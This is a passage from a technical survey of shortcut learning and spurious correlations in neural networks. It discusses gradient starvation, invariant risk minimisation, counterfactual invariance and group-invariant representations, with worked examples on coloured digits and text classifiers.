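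The paper illustrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly allows a straight line to separate the classes with a margin of 0.1. The network then uses almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation do not restore the curved boundary.

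If starvation is the problem, keeping the outputs small should help, because the factor above then stays well away from zero. The paper's method, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared outputs. On the coloured digits, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colour, since it also scored 9.4% on the images without digits, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

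This result does not show that starvation was the whole problem. Some of these digits have flipped labels, so the first cause also applies. Penalising the squared outputs makes the best predictor less confident but does not change the label it chooses for each combination of shape and colour, so it still follows the colour. The network with the penalty scored only 70.0% in training, far below the 85% available. The paper also acknowledges that the experimenters tuned all the methods using the test environment, which is impossible when the future distribution is unknown.

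Starvation is also less complete when the shortcut has exceptions. If the colour is wrong in one image in ten, those images continue to influence the weights strongly. The network can reduce the loss on them by learning the shape, or it can memorise them, as the networks of Shah and colleagues apparently did.

### Too few examples

In a small sample, some irrelevant features match the labels by chance. Suppose images have 1,000 irrelevant features, each a fair coin toss. With 10 images, we expect about one feature to match every label. With 20 images, the expected number is about 0.001. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list this sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations.

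A small sample may also contain too few counterexamples to a real correlation. If colour matches shape in 90% of cases, a sample of 20 images has a 12% chance of containing no mismatches, in which case a colour rule and a shape rule fit it equally well. With 100 images, the chance is below 1 in 30,000.

Counterexamples can be scarce even in a large data set. CelebA contains 162,000 training portraits of celebrities, and Sagawa and colleagues devised a test in which a network must tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the portraits, or 0.85%, show blond men. In *Gradient Starvation*, a network trained by empirical risk minimisation was right on 94.61% of the test portraits overall but on only 40.35% in its worst subgroup, the blond men. Another method, which uses the subgroup labels to improve the worst result, reached 87.78% on that subgroup, so the portraits contain the necessary information.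 Its overall accuracy was lower, at 91.76%, probably because some hair is hard to classify and gender is then useful evidence on the training distribution. If so, both causes are at work in CelebA.

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the training method determines which one it finds. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with linear predictors. The label is a million times a weighted sum of the first half of the input variables, which are its causes. The second half are effects of the label, scaled up by a million in one environment and by ten million in the other. Predicting from the causes therefore requires far larger coefficients than predicting from the effects. With half as many examples as input variables, many combinations of coefficients fit perfectly, and the usual methods find the one with the smallest coefficients, which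 relies mainly on the effects. Given enough examples from both environments, only the rule based on the causes fits exactly.

The standard response to a small sample is regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, but this can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) consider a relevant feature and a shortcut that are perfectly correlated, without knowing which is which. L1 regularisation, which penalises the coefficients' absolute values and sets many of them to zero, may keep the shortcut and drop the relevant feature. Under their assumptions, L2 regularisation, which penalises the coefficients' squares, shrinks the shortcut's coefficient but can also shrink the relevant feature's.

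### What more data can change

More data from the same distribution reduces the third part of the learning problem. Chance correlations disappear, and the number of counterexamples grows, which makes them harder to memorise. More data does not reliably overcome the preference for simple features, since the networks of Shah and colleagues already had enough examples to learn the complex features.

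If the correlation is perfect, more data of the same kind does not help. *Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn from the book to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both rules would still score perfectly on a thousand more books with arrows.

The first cause also remains no matter how large the sample is. With a billion coloured digits, the colour would still be right in 65% of the images where it disagrees with the shape, and only the estimate of this share would become more precise. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that systematic biases in collections of photographs persist even when the data set grows by orders of magnitude.

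The best rule changes only if the distribution changes. Makar and colleagues prove, for their causal model, that once the label and the irrelevant factor are independent, the best predictor uses only the relevant part of the input. If the irrelevant factor is known for each training example, weighting the examples can produce this independence. For the coloured digits, each image whose colour disagrees with its label gets a weight of 3.33, and each of the others gets 0.59. The colour then matches the label half the time by weight, so the best rule follows the shape and scores 75%. But the 15% of images with a mismatched colour now carry half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on a small part of the sample. Makar and colleagues add a constraint on the representation to reduce the variance this causes. Weighting cannot break the correlation if the sample has no mismatched images.

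### Evidence from photographs and text

Much of the early evidence came from image recognition. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues described networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach and one that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Standard networks also relied more on texture than on shape, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset, which made such failures easier to measure by correlating the type of bird with the background.

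More recently, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in collections of book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They produced the correlations through three of the mechanisms described earlier. The planted feature was usually informative in training and misleading at test. The table gives the accuracy of empirical risk minimisation before and after this reversal.

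| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the feature | 81.4% → 11.7% | 81.0% → 41.7% | 81.2% → 14.7% |
| Common cause | 86.9% → 50.1% | 86.2% → 24.4% | 74.0% → 62.2% |
| Selection | 84.3% → 54.4% | 92.6% → 75.6% | 79.4% → 20.9% |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases. In the first row, the planted feature was a word inserted throughout the text, which agreed with the label 80% of the time in training and never at test. A rule that used only this word would score 80% in training and 0% at test, and the results for book reviews and films are close to that. The smaller drop for news fits the statistical explanation, because news topics are easier to identify from the rest of the text. With invariant risk minimisation, which discourages reliance on features whose link to the label varies between environments, accuracy after the reversal was 79.8%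 for news but 67.2% for book reviews.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested the statistical cause more directly by flipping labels while leaving the shortcut unchanged. As they flipped more labels, the relevant text became less informative, and the model trained by empirical risk minimisation relied more on the shortcut.

They found a similar pattern with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in biographies. They chose pairs of professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, and sampled the training data so that gender matched the typical pattern 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. They also flipped 25% of the labels. In the test data, they reversed the correlation between gender and profession. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs with the most similar biographies, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five least similar,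 such as rapper and nurse. Gender adds more information when the rest of the text separates the professions less well, although similarity did not fully explain the differences between pairs.

In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. The model was right on 75.9% of unmodified reviews, 87.0% of reviews with a name that matched the label and 57.4% of those with a misleading name.

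All these experiments used DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, and trained only a linear layer on top of its fixed representations. They show that pre-training does not by itself prevent shortcuts, but they do not measure how much larger models, or models whose weights are all retrained, rely on them. Grunenwald and colleagues leave full retraining to future work. The calculation for the coloured digits makes no assumption about a model's size, so a larger model trained to minimise the average loss on the same data would also gain from using the colour. The calculation does not apply directly to a model that receives a task only through written instructions, because that model was not trained on the correlated examples.

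## Three meanings of an invariant representation

Empirical risk minimisation does not penalise a network for using Zs when Zs helps prediction, so training needs a further requirement. The usual one is that the representation should be "invariant", but the meaning of that word differs between papers. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) points out that methods built on the different meanings often contradict one another, and that none consistently beats empirical risk minimisation on benchmarks with real shifts between environments.

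Three conditions matter here. E stands for the environment that an example comes from, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

- Stable label relation: Y ⊥ E | φ(X). Among examples with the same representation, each label is equally common in every environment.
- Independence from Zs: either φ(X) ⊥ Zs, or φ(X) ⊥ Zs | Y. The representation has the same distribution whatever the value of Zs, either over all examples or among those with the same label.
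- Counterfactual invariance: φ(X(z)) = φ(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if Zs had been z and all else had stayed the same.

The three meanings also require different data to check. To check for a stable label relation, we need examples from at least two environments and a record of which environment each came from, but we don't need to know what Zs is. We can check independence from Zs within a single environment, but only if we have a record of Zs, or a stand-in for it, for each example. To check counterfactual invariance, we need pairs of inputs that differ only in Zs. Such pairs are easy to make for coloured digits. For text, people approximate them by swapping names, using generative models or paying someone to rewrite passages. Veitch and colleagues note that it is difficult to change a document's sentiment automatically.

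### Telling the conditions apart

Four examples show how the conditions come apart.

In the original coloured digits, shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, and repainting a digit doesn't change its shape. But shape and colour are both correlated with the label, so they are also correlated with each other, matching in 67.5% of the pooled training images. They are independent only among images with the same label.

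In the version of the digits where selection produces the correlation between colour and label, with no label flips, the shape determines the label. So the full image, used as its own representation, has a stable relation to the label even though it still contains the colour.

Now suppose that half of all digits have thick strokes, regardless of digit and colour. Let a representation be 1 for thick red and thin green digits and 0 for the others. Half of the red images and half of the green ones get a 1, so the representation is independent of colour, but switching any image's colour between red and green changes its value.

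The last example, from Wang and Veitch, is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting affected the photographs but not the patients' blood vessels. Suppose 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a damaged vessel. If half of a clinic's patients are ill, a patient with a damaged vessel has a 90% chance of having the disease, but if a tenth are ill, the chance is 50%. Suppose also that staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, so lighting and disease are correlated.

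| Representation | Stable label relation | Independent of Zs | Independent of Zs given the label | Counterfactually invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, original digits | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Complete image, selected digits | yes | no | no | no |
| Match of stroke and colour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Damaged vessel, share of ill patients varies | no | no | yes | yes |

A representation that is the same for every input is counterfactually invariant and independent of Zs. If each label is equally common in every environment, the representation's relation to the label is also stable. But such a representation is useless for prediction, so training methods always combine an invariance condition with the ordinary prediction loss.

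### From invariant causal prediction to invariant risk minimisation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) used the stable label relation to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for variables such that the label's distribution given those variables is the same in every environment, and treats them as the label's direct causes. Suppose the coloured digits came as a table with one column for shape and one for colour. Colour's link with the label differs between the two training environments, so the relation is stable for shape alone but not for colour alone or for both columns together.

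As Behnam and Wang point out, this method tests variables that someone has already measured and does not learn a representation. In an image, the measured variables are pixels, and no pixel is the shape. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns φ together with a classifier w:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

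Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint means that refitting the classifier to any single environment would not lower its loss there. This is slightly weaker than requiring a stable label relation, because only the best classifier has to be the same in every environment. With squared error, for example, the best prediction is the average label, so the spread of the labels around that average may vary between environments.

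The constraint is expensive to check, since each candidate φ would require a separate optimisation for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. The network φ now outputs the score itself, and a "dummy classifier" multiplies this score by a number w that stays fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over φ.

The derivative measures whether the loss in environment e would fall if all scores were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling would reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the squared derivative during training, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply estimates of the derivative from two separate random batches, because squaring a single noisy estimate gives a value that is too large on average.

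For the digits, we can calculate the penalty by hand. A rule that uses only colour gives red images a score a and green ones −a. If the colour matches the label with probability q, the derivative is

a · (s − q), where s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

is the probability that the rule assigns to the label indicated by the colour. The penalty is zero if the rule ignores colour (a = 0) or if s equals q. Since q is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, no rule that uses only colour has zero penalty in both. A rule that uses only shape does, with s = 0.75.

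### Known failures of IRM

One problem is that the penalty is often very small. The most accurate rule on the training digits follows the colour when the two cues conflict. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.71, and its penalties to only 0.0067. The shape rule has no penalty, but its losses add up to 1.12. The colour-following rule therefore has the lower objective until λ reaches about 62, even though it fails at test. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports that IRMv1 can fail to find invariant predictions when its penalty is close to zero. The paper proposes adapting the parameters and then computing the loss on different environments. It also notes an advantage of the penalty over the exact constraint. In a finite sample, the shape might match the label 74% of the time in one environment and 76% in the other, and the exact constraint could then reject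 the shape rule.

A second problem is having too few environments. In the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues show that each environment confines the solutions to an ellipsoid, so the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids intersect. With few environments, the intersection can also contain predictors that mix several spurious features. Suppose the images have a coloured border as well as a coloured digit. The digit's colour matches the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other, and the border's colour matches it in 80% and 90%. If the two cues are independent given the label, then in both environments both cues match the label in 72% of images, only one does in 26%, and neither does in 2%. A representation that counts how many cues indicate "high" therefore has the same relation to the label in both environments, though neither cue does on its own. That relation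 would change in a third environment where each cue matches the label 70% of the time.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) established that, for linear models, the guarantee holds only if the number of environments exceeds the number of spurious features. This condition is hard to meet with photographs, which may have hundreds of spurious features. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) addresses this by extracting features with IRM and then using a second criterion, based on conditional entropy, to filter out spurious features that look invariant. This helps only if the spurious features differ from the relevant ones by that criterion.

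Non-linear networks can also keep the penalty small without being invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a representation that omits Zs for nearly all inputs of the kind seen in training but includes it for all others. The penalty is tiny because only Zs contributes to it and the representation rarely includes Zs during training. In a new environment where Zs takes very different values, the network behaves like one trained by empirical risk minimisation. The more dimensions Zs has, the smaller the penalty can be. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses this problem with a method that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, finds a predictor that is invariant in all environments, including those absent from training.

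Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, IRM may have no useful solution. In the retina example, the best prediction from a damaged vessel depends on what fraction of a clinic's patients are ill, so no single classifier is best everywhere. Wang and Veitch show that this is typical when the label causes the features and its frequency varies. They propose weighting the examples so that each label is equally common in every environment. They observe that practitioners often do this without documenting it, and argue that the weighting changes the causal assumption behind the method. If a hidden variable acts directly on the label and its distribution varies, there may be no stable predictor unless its effect and that of Zc are additive.

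### IRM on text shortcuts

Earlier tests of IRM on text gave mixed results. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, a broad benchmark found no consistent advantage for IRM. They also describe a study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the environments were text genres. It did better when the experimenters constructed the environments so that a known bias varied between them.

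Grunenwald and colleagues also constructed their environments this way, and IRM was more accurate than empirical risk minimisation in all nine settings after the shortcut reversed. The gains ranged from 6.9 percentage points, for film descriptions with a common cause (from 62.2% to 69.1%), to 58.1 points, for film descriptions with a planted word (from 14.7% to 72.8%). On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. IRM's advantage generally shrank when they made the two environments more alike, and with identical environments IRM has no instability to detect. Flipping more labels affected IRM much less than empirical risk minimisation.

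In the biographies, where gender correlates with profession, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% across ten pairs of professions. It improved every pair, but for attorney and paralegal it reached only 47.1%, still below a coin toss. The actors' names in film reviews show the cost of a strong penalty:

| | Unmodified review | Name matches the label | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
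| Empirical risk minimisation | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

With λ at 10, IRM slightly improved the overall test accuracy but remained far more sensitive to the names.

These are the clearest positive results for IRM on text, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters trained only a linear layer, which rules out most of the non-linear failures. They kept label frequencies the same across environments and designed two environments to expose each shortcut. They also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the shifted data, which a practitioner would not have. In the experiments with a common cause, they varied only how closely the shortcut followed that cause. They explain that IRM would fail if the influence of the common cause on the label varied instead, because no stable relation would remain.

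### What counterfactual invariance implies

The other route starts from counterfactual invariance and asks what it implies for ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that if a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Zs, then:

- if the label causes the features, f(X) ⊥ Zs | Y;
- if the features cause the label, and Zs and the label may have a common cause but there is no selection, f(X) ⊥ Zs;
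- if the features cause the label, the data may be selected but there is no common cause, and the association is purely spurious, f(X) ⊥ Zs | Y.

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only Zc, the part of the input that Zs does not influence. When a star rating causes the wording of a film review, Zc consists of the effects of the rating plus unrelated noise. Once we know the rating, knowing the film's genre therefore adds no information about Zc.

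Suppose instead that the text of a product review causes its helpful votes, and that the type of product affects both the sentiment and the votes but not the quality of the text. Quality and sentiment are then independent across all reviews but dependent among those with many votes. A poorly written review with many votes is more likely to be of a book, because book buyers vote generously. Book reviews also tend to be positive, so such a review is more likely to be positive too.

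Selection links Zs to Zc only through the label, so the link disappears once the label is fixed. In the selected digits, for example, shape and colour are strongly correlated over the whole data set but independent among the high digits and among the low ones.

Imposing the wrong independence can make a predictor more dependent on Zs. In the original coloured digits, 67.5% of the red training images show a high digit, against 32.5% of the green ones. A predictor that uses only shape therefore cannot be independent of colour unless it makes the same prediction for every image. If training enforces that independence, the network can achieve it by using colour to compensate, for instance by predicting "low" for some high digits because they are red, so that repainting those digits would change the prediction.

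The theorem also assumes that Zc and Zs share no common cause. The example of the two clerks violates this assumption, because each clerk tends to write certain digits and use a certain pen. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their procedure is too strict and discards useful information.

The independences are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. They concern distributions, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns each individual input, so more data of the same kind cannot establish it. Whether stroke and colour match, for example, satisfies both independences but changes whenever someone repaints a digit. A predictor may respond to values of Zs that never occur in training, such as the colour blue. A common cause missing from the graph may also hide the influence of Zs.

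Counterfactual invariance provides some protection in new environments. Under conditions similar to those of the theorem, Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss among such predictors in any environment with the same graph and label frequencies. When there is a common cause, the result also requires that the effects of Zc and the common cause on the label be additive. A predictor that is not counterfactually invariant may still do better. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more helpful reviews, length helps predict helpfulness in every environment, but a predictor invariant to sentiment cannot use it.

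### Testing the theorem on text

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, with a penalty on how much the distribution of f(X) differed between two values of Zs. One version of the penalty compared all examples, and the other compared only examples with the same label. They predicted that the version matching the causal graph would work better.

They first added a shortcut to Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery by altering the words "the" and "a" according to a random variable correlated with the star rating. Because they controlled the alteration, they could reverse it and compare the predictions for each review before and after. The rating causes the text, so the penalty that matches this causal structure compares reviews with the same rating. With this penalty, reversing the alteration changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases. The best result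 with the other penalty was 2.8%, and applying that penalty strongly greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary data.

Next they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment and predicted either the number of helpful votes, which the text causes, or whether the product was tagged as clothing, which causes the text. They made test pairs by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. For the clothing tag, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed, but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. Without a penalty, the predictor of helpful votes did worse than chance once the correlation moved far enough in the opposite direction.

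The same pattern appeared in MNLI, a natural language inference data set in which annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label and often used words such as "not" for contradictions. The penalty that compares examples with the same label greatly improved accuracy on the worst data subgroup, while the other penalty did not help. Too strong a penalty made the network give the same answer to every input. These experiments support the theorem's prediction about which penalty to use, but they do not establish counterfactual invariance in general, because the adjective swaps test only a narrow range of changes in sentiment.

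### Choosing the condition from the data

Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of causal graph to the analyst. Behnam and Wang propose a method, SaCRL, that selects it during training. It uses environment labels instead of a record of Zs and considers three graphs, for which Wang and Veitch had shown that counterfactual invariance implies:

- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y if the label causes the features;
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X) if the features cause the label and the hidden common cause reaches the label only through them;
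- φ(X) ⊥ E if the features cause the label and the hidden common cause acts directly on the label and on Zs.

These resemble the conditions on Zs, but E and Zs are different variables. In Veitch and colleagues' example, Zs could be the sentiment of a review and E the website it came from. We do not expect the quality of a review to be invariant to the website.

SaCRL measures how far the current representation violates each of the three conditions and gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation, concentrating the weight further as training proceeds. This assumes that a predictive representation can satisfy the true graph's condition, while satisfying another condition would require discarding useful information. On artificial data generated from a graph in which the label causes the features, SaCRL identified the graph in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000.

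Behnam and Wang then trained on 5,000 coloured digits from each of two environments and tested with the colour correlation reversed. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Requirement | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | none | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| IRM | same best classifier in every environment | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| VREx | similar losses across environments | 24.3% ± 12.8 |
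| CIRCE | independence of the environment given the label | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | selected during training | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

SaCRL scored highest, at 45.2%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang say that IRM fell below empirical risk minimisation because it enforced the invariance of the wrong graph, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and the shape in this data set satisfies all three conditions, including the one IRM relaxes. Lin and colleagues, using images of the same design, obtained 66.4% with IRM. The training setup is a more likely explanation. Behnam and Wang searched penalty weights from 0.5 to 5, and if they used that range for IRM too, it was far below the value of about 62 calculated above. Enforcing the right condition is also not enough, since CIRCE enforces the condition of the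 graph that Behnam and Wang consider correct and still scored about the same as a pure colour rule.

They chose the penalty weight by test accuracy, so even the 45.2% is optimistic. They also recommend at least three training environments, but this experiment had two.

On three benchmarks of photographs and drawings, SaCRL beat empirical risk minimisation by 2.1 to 4.4 points on average when the experimenters kept a pre-trained image network fixed. In the one test where they retrained the whole network, the advantage disappeared (95.0% against 95.1%). On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their statistical test rejected all three conditions in every split, so the graph SaCRL selected was only the closest fit among the three candidates.

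## The argument for invariance under a transformation group

The independences that Veitch and colleagues derived are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, and training with them requires a record of Zs for each example. If we can write down a group of transformations that change Zs, we can instead directly require the representation to stay the same under them. This needs neither environment labels nor the value of Zs in any image.

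The argument that this removes the shortcut has four premises. Here g is a member of the group, and x(zc, zs) is the image that the factor values zc and zs produce.

1. The group's transformations change Zs and leave Zc alone: g·x(zc, zs) = x(zc, zs*) for some value zs*.
2. The label's mechanism ignores Zs: Y := r(Zc, N_Y).
3. The group can turn any value of Zs into any other: for every image and every value zs′, some g gives the image that value.
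4. The representation is constant on every orbit: φ(g·x) = φ(x).

The conclusion is that φ(X) depends on Zc only, so no predictor built on φ can use the shortcut.

To prove it, take two images x(zc, zs) and x(zc, zs′) that differ only in Zs. By premise 3, some g changes zs to zs′ in the first image, and by premise 1, g leaves zc unchanged. So g·x(zc, zs) = x(zc, zs′), and premise 4 gives φ(x(zc, zs)) = φ(x(zc, zs′)). This holds for any zs and zs′, so φ(x(zc, zs)) = k(zc) for some function k, and every prediction has the form w(k(zc)).

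The label does not appear in the proof. Premise 2 makes the result useful by ensuring that the discarded factor is not part of the task's mechanism.

The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that φ keeps Zc, since a constant representation satisfies it too. An invariant representation can keep at most the information in a maximal invariant, which *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) defines as an invariant function with a different value on each orbit. Every other invariant function is a function of it. If different values of Zc never produce the same image, premises 1 and 3 imply that each orbit is exactly the set of images that share one value of Zc. Zc is then a maximal invariant, so an invariant representation can keep all the information about it.

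### The argument applied to the red-green swap

For the coloured digits, the group consists of the identity e and the swap s, which exchanges the two colours and leaves every stroke in place. The label's equation, Y := high(W) ⊕ N_Y, doesn't contain the colour.

To satisfy premise 4, we can add the two channels together, which gives back the grey image W. We can also take any network ψ and average its output over the orbit:

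φ(x) = ½(ψ(x) + ψ(s·x)).

Swapping the colours of x exchanges the two terms and leaves the average unchanged. A red seven and a green seven therefore have the same representation and get the same prediction, whatever w is. The best such predictor is the shape rule, which is 75% accurate in every environment.

The proof holds however strong the correlation is. If every high digit in training were red and every low one green, weighting the examples would fail, but swapping the colours would still work, because the knowledge that colour is irrelevant comes from the person who chose the group, not from the data.

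### Transformations that also change Zc

A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so rotation can change which digit an image shows. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculated the minimum error that results from imposing invariance in such cases. An invariant classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label, so the share it gets wrong is at least the share of images that do not have the orbit's most common label. If an orbit contains 60% sixes and 40% nines, the classifier gets at least 40% of its images wrong.

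They tested this with a network invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. If sixes and nines make up a fifth of the printed digits, and each 6 is exactly an upside-down 9, the network must misclassify at least half of these digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary convolutional network.

| | All digits | 2 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
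| Printed, ordinary network | 96.62% | 97.06% | 94.93% | 96.13% |
| Printed, invariant network | 92.50% | 96.94% | 63.08% | 76.17% |
| Handwritten, ordinary network | 98.21% | 98.62% | 97.99% | 96.81% |
| Handwritten, invariant network | 96.15% | 91.84% | 93.71% | 95.34% |

The invariant network did slightly better than 90% on the printed digits, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6. The two digits are easier to tell apart in handwriting, where the largest loss was on the 2. Wang and colleagues explain that a reflected 2 can look like a 5, and that a 4 can look like a 7 after a quarter turn and a reflection.

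Confusing 6 with 9 does not affect the low-or-high label, because both digits are high. But 2 and 4 are low while 5 and 7 are high, so adding reflections to the group would harm even this simpler task.

### Labels that depend on Zs

Premise 2 fails if annotators use colour to label digits too blurred to read, the possibility that Qin and colleagues raised. Suppose they do this for a tenth of the digits, half of them labelled low and half high. A colour-invariant predictor can only guess these labels, so it gets about 5% of all images wrong for this reason alone. A predictor that used colour for the illegible digits and shape for the others would avoid these errors in every environment where annotators followed the same practice, so invariance here discards information that determines some of the labels without making the predictor more robust.

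### Groups that cannot reach every value of Zs

If a third of the digits were blue, the red-green swap would leave them blue. The orbits would be {red seven, green seven} and {blue seven}, so an invariant representation could still record whether a digit was blue. If most blue digits were high, a network could use blueness as a shortcut. Invariance under the group of all six channel permutations prevents this, because the group can turn any of the three colours into any other.

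Hue is a less obvious case. The HSV colour system describes a colour by its saturation, its brightness and its hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) defines a hue shift as adding a constant to this angle, and treats shifts by multiples of 360/n degrees as a group. In red, green and blue coordinates, these shifts are rotations about the line where all three values are equal. A shift by 120 degrees turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into pure green, (0, 1, 0), and a pale red, (1, ½, ½), into an equally pale green, (½, 1, ½).

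Shifting a colour's hue leaves its saturation unchanged. Suppose the high digits are mostly pure red and the low ones mostly pale green. A representation invariant to hue can't distinguish red from green, but it can still distinguish pure from pale. If every red digit is pure and every green one is pale, saturation predicts the label exactly as well as hue does, so requiring invariance to hue doesn't weaken the shortcut.

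In this example, the maximal invariant is Zc together with the saturation, not Zc alone. In general, the group must act on every aspect of Zs that correlates with the label, because invariance to one aspect gives no protection against another.

### Changes that cannot be undone

Many irrelevant changes to a photograph do not form a group. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) considers families of blurs in which one blur followed by another is again a blur. Such a family is a semigroup, meaning that its members can be combined but need not have inverses. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) points out that transformations that form a group cannot remove information from the input, because each one must be reversible. Cropping removes information, as does putting one object in front of another.

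The lack of inverses can make exact invariance impossible to combine with good prediction. Consider a patch that covers the left half of a digit. In some handwriting, the right half of an 8 is the same as the right half of a 3. If the representation must ignore the patch, then

φ(3) = φ(covered 3) = φ(covered 8) = φ(8),

although 3 is low and 8 is high. A patch large enough to hide any digit would make φ the same for all of them. This cannot happen with a group, whose orbits never overlap.

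Invariance does not always require transformations to have inverses. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* groups images into classes of blur-equivalent images and constructs quantities that stay the same within each class. Whether this helps depends on how much relevant detail the blur destroys. For crops and occlusion, it is more sensible to aim for a representation that changes little as long as enough of the object remains visible.

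### Correlation with Zs can remain

The argument shows that the representation stays the same when Zs changes in a single image, but the representation can still be statistically dependent on Zs. In the pooled training data of the coloured digits, shape alone predicts colour with 67.5% accuracy. So predicting Zs from a representation does not prove that the representation responds to Zs.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a software library for testing classifiers when the relation between a text's source and its label changes. It derives a benefit of invariance from Veitch and colleagues' result that, if the label causes the features, an invariant predictor's prediction is independent of Zs given the label. The distribution of predictions then depends only on how the predictor performs for each label and how common each label is. The link between Zs and the label can therefore change without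 affecting the overall error rate, provided the label frequencies stay the same.

Suppose a predictor that uses only shape is right for 90% of the images labelled "high" and 60% of those labelled "low". The two labels are equally common, so its overall accuracy is 75%. In training, 85% of the red images are high and 85% of the green ones are low, so its accuracy is 85.5% on red images and 64.5% on green ones. At test, 90% of the red images are low and 90% of the green ones are high, so its accuracy is 63% on red images and 87% on green ones. The difference in accuracy between colours reverses even though the predictor never uses colour, while its overall accuracy stays at 75%.

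### Accuracy in training can fall

The best possible training accuracy on the coloured digits falls from 85% to 75% once the representation ignores colour. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) shows that if the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same when the group transforms the inputs, a maximal invariant contains everything in the input that helps predict the label, so there would be no such loss. The coloured training images violate this condition, since swapping the colours changes the share of images whose colour matches the label from 85% to 15%.

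Accuracy can also fall when no orbit contains conflicting labels. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Slightly different shades of grey marked the two sides of the workspace. One network was equivariant to horizontal reflection, so if the scene was reflected, the network's action had to be reflected too. It could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded in 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. Reflected scenes never occurred in the data, so no two scenes required contradictory actions, and the symmetry only made the problem harder to learn.

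A fall in training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the chosen group was right. Accuracy falls on the printed digits because the group makes 6 and 9 indistinguishable, and on the coloured digits because the group removes the shortcut, as intended.

### Mouli and Ribeiro's causal model

So far we have assumed that the image has two factors and that the group acts on one of them. Mouli and Ribeiro build the transformations into the causal model itself. Every image starts as a hidden canonical image, such as an upright digit in standard colours, and then passes through transformations of two kinds. Those in the group G_D affect the label and those in the group G_I do not. With slightly simplified notation, the equations are:

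- X_hid := c(U), the canonical image
- X := T(U_D, U_I) ∘ X_hid, the observed image
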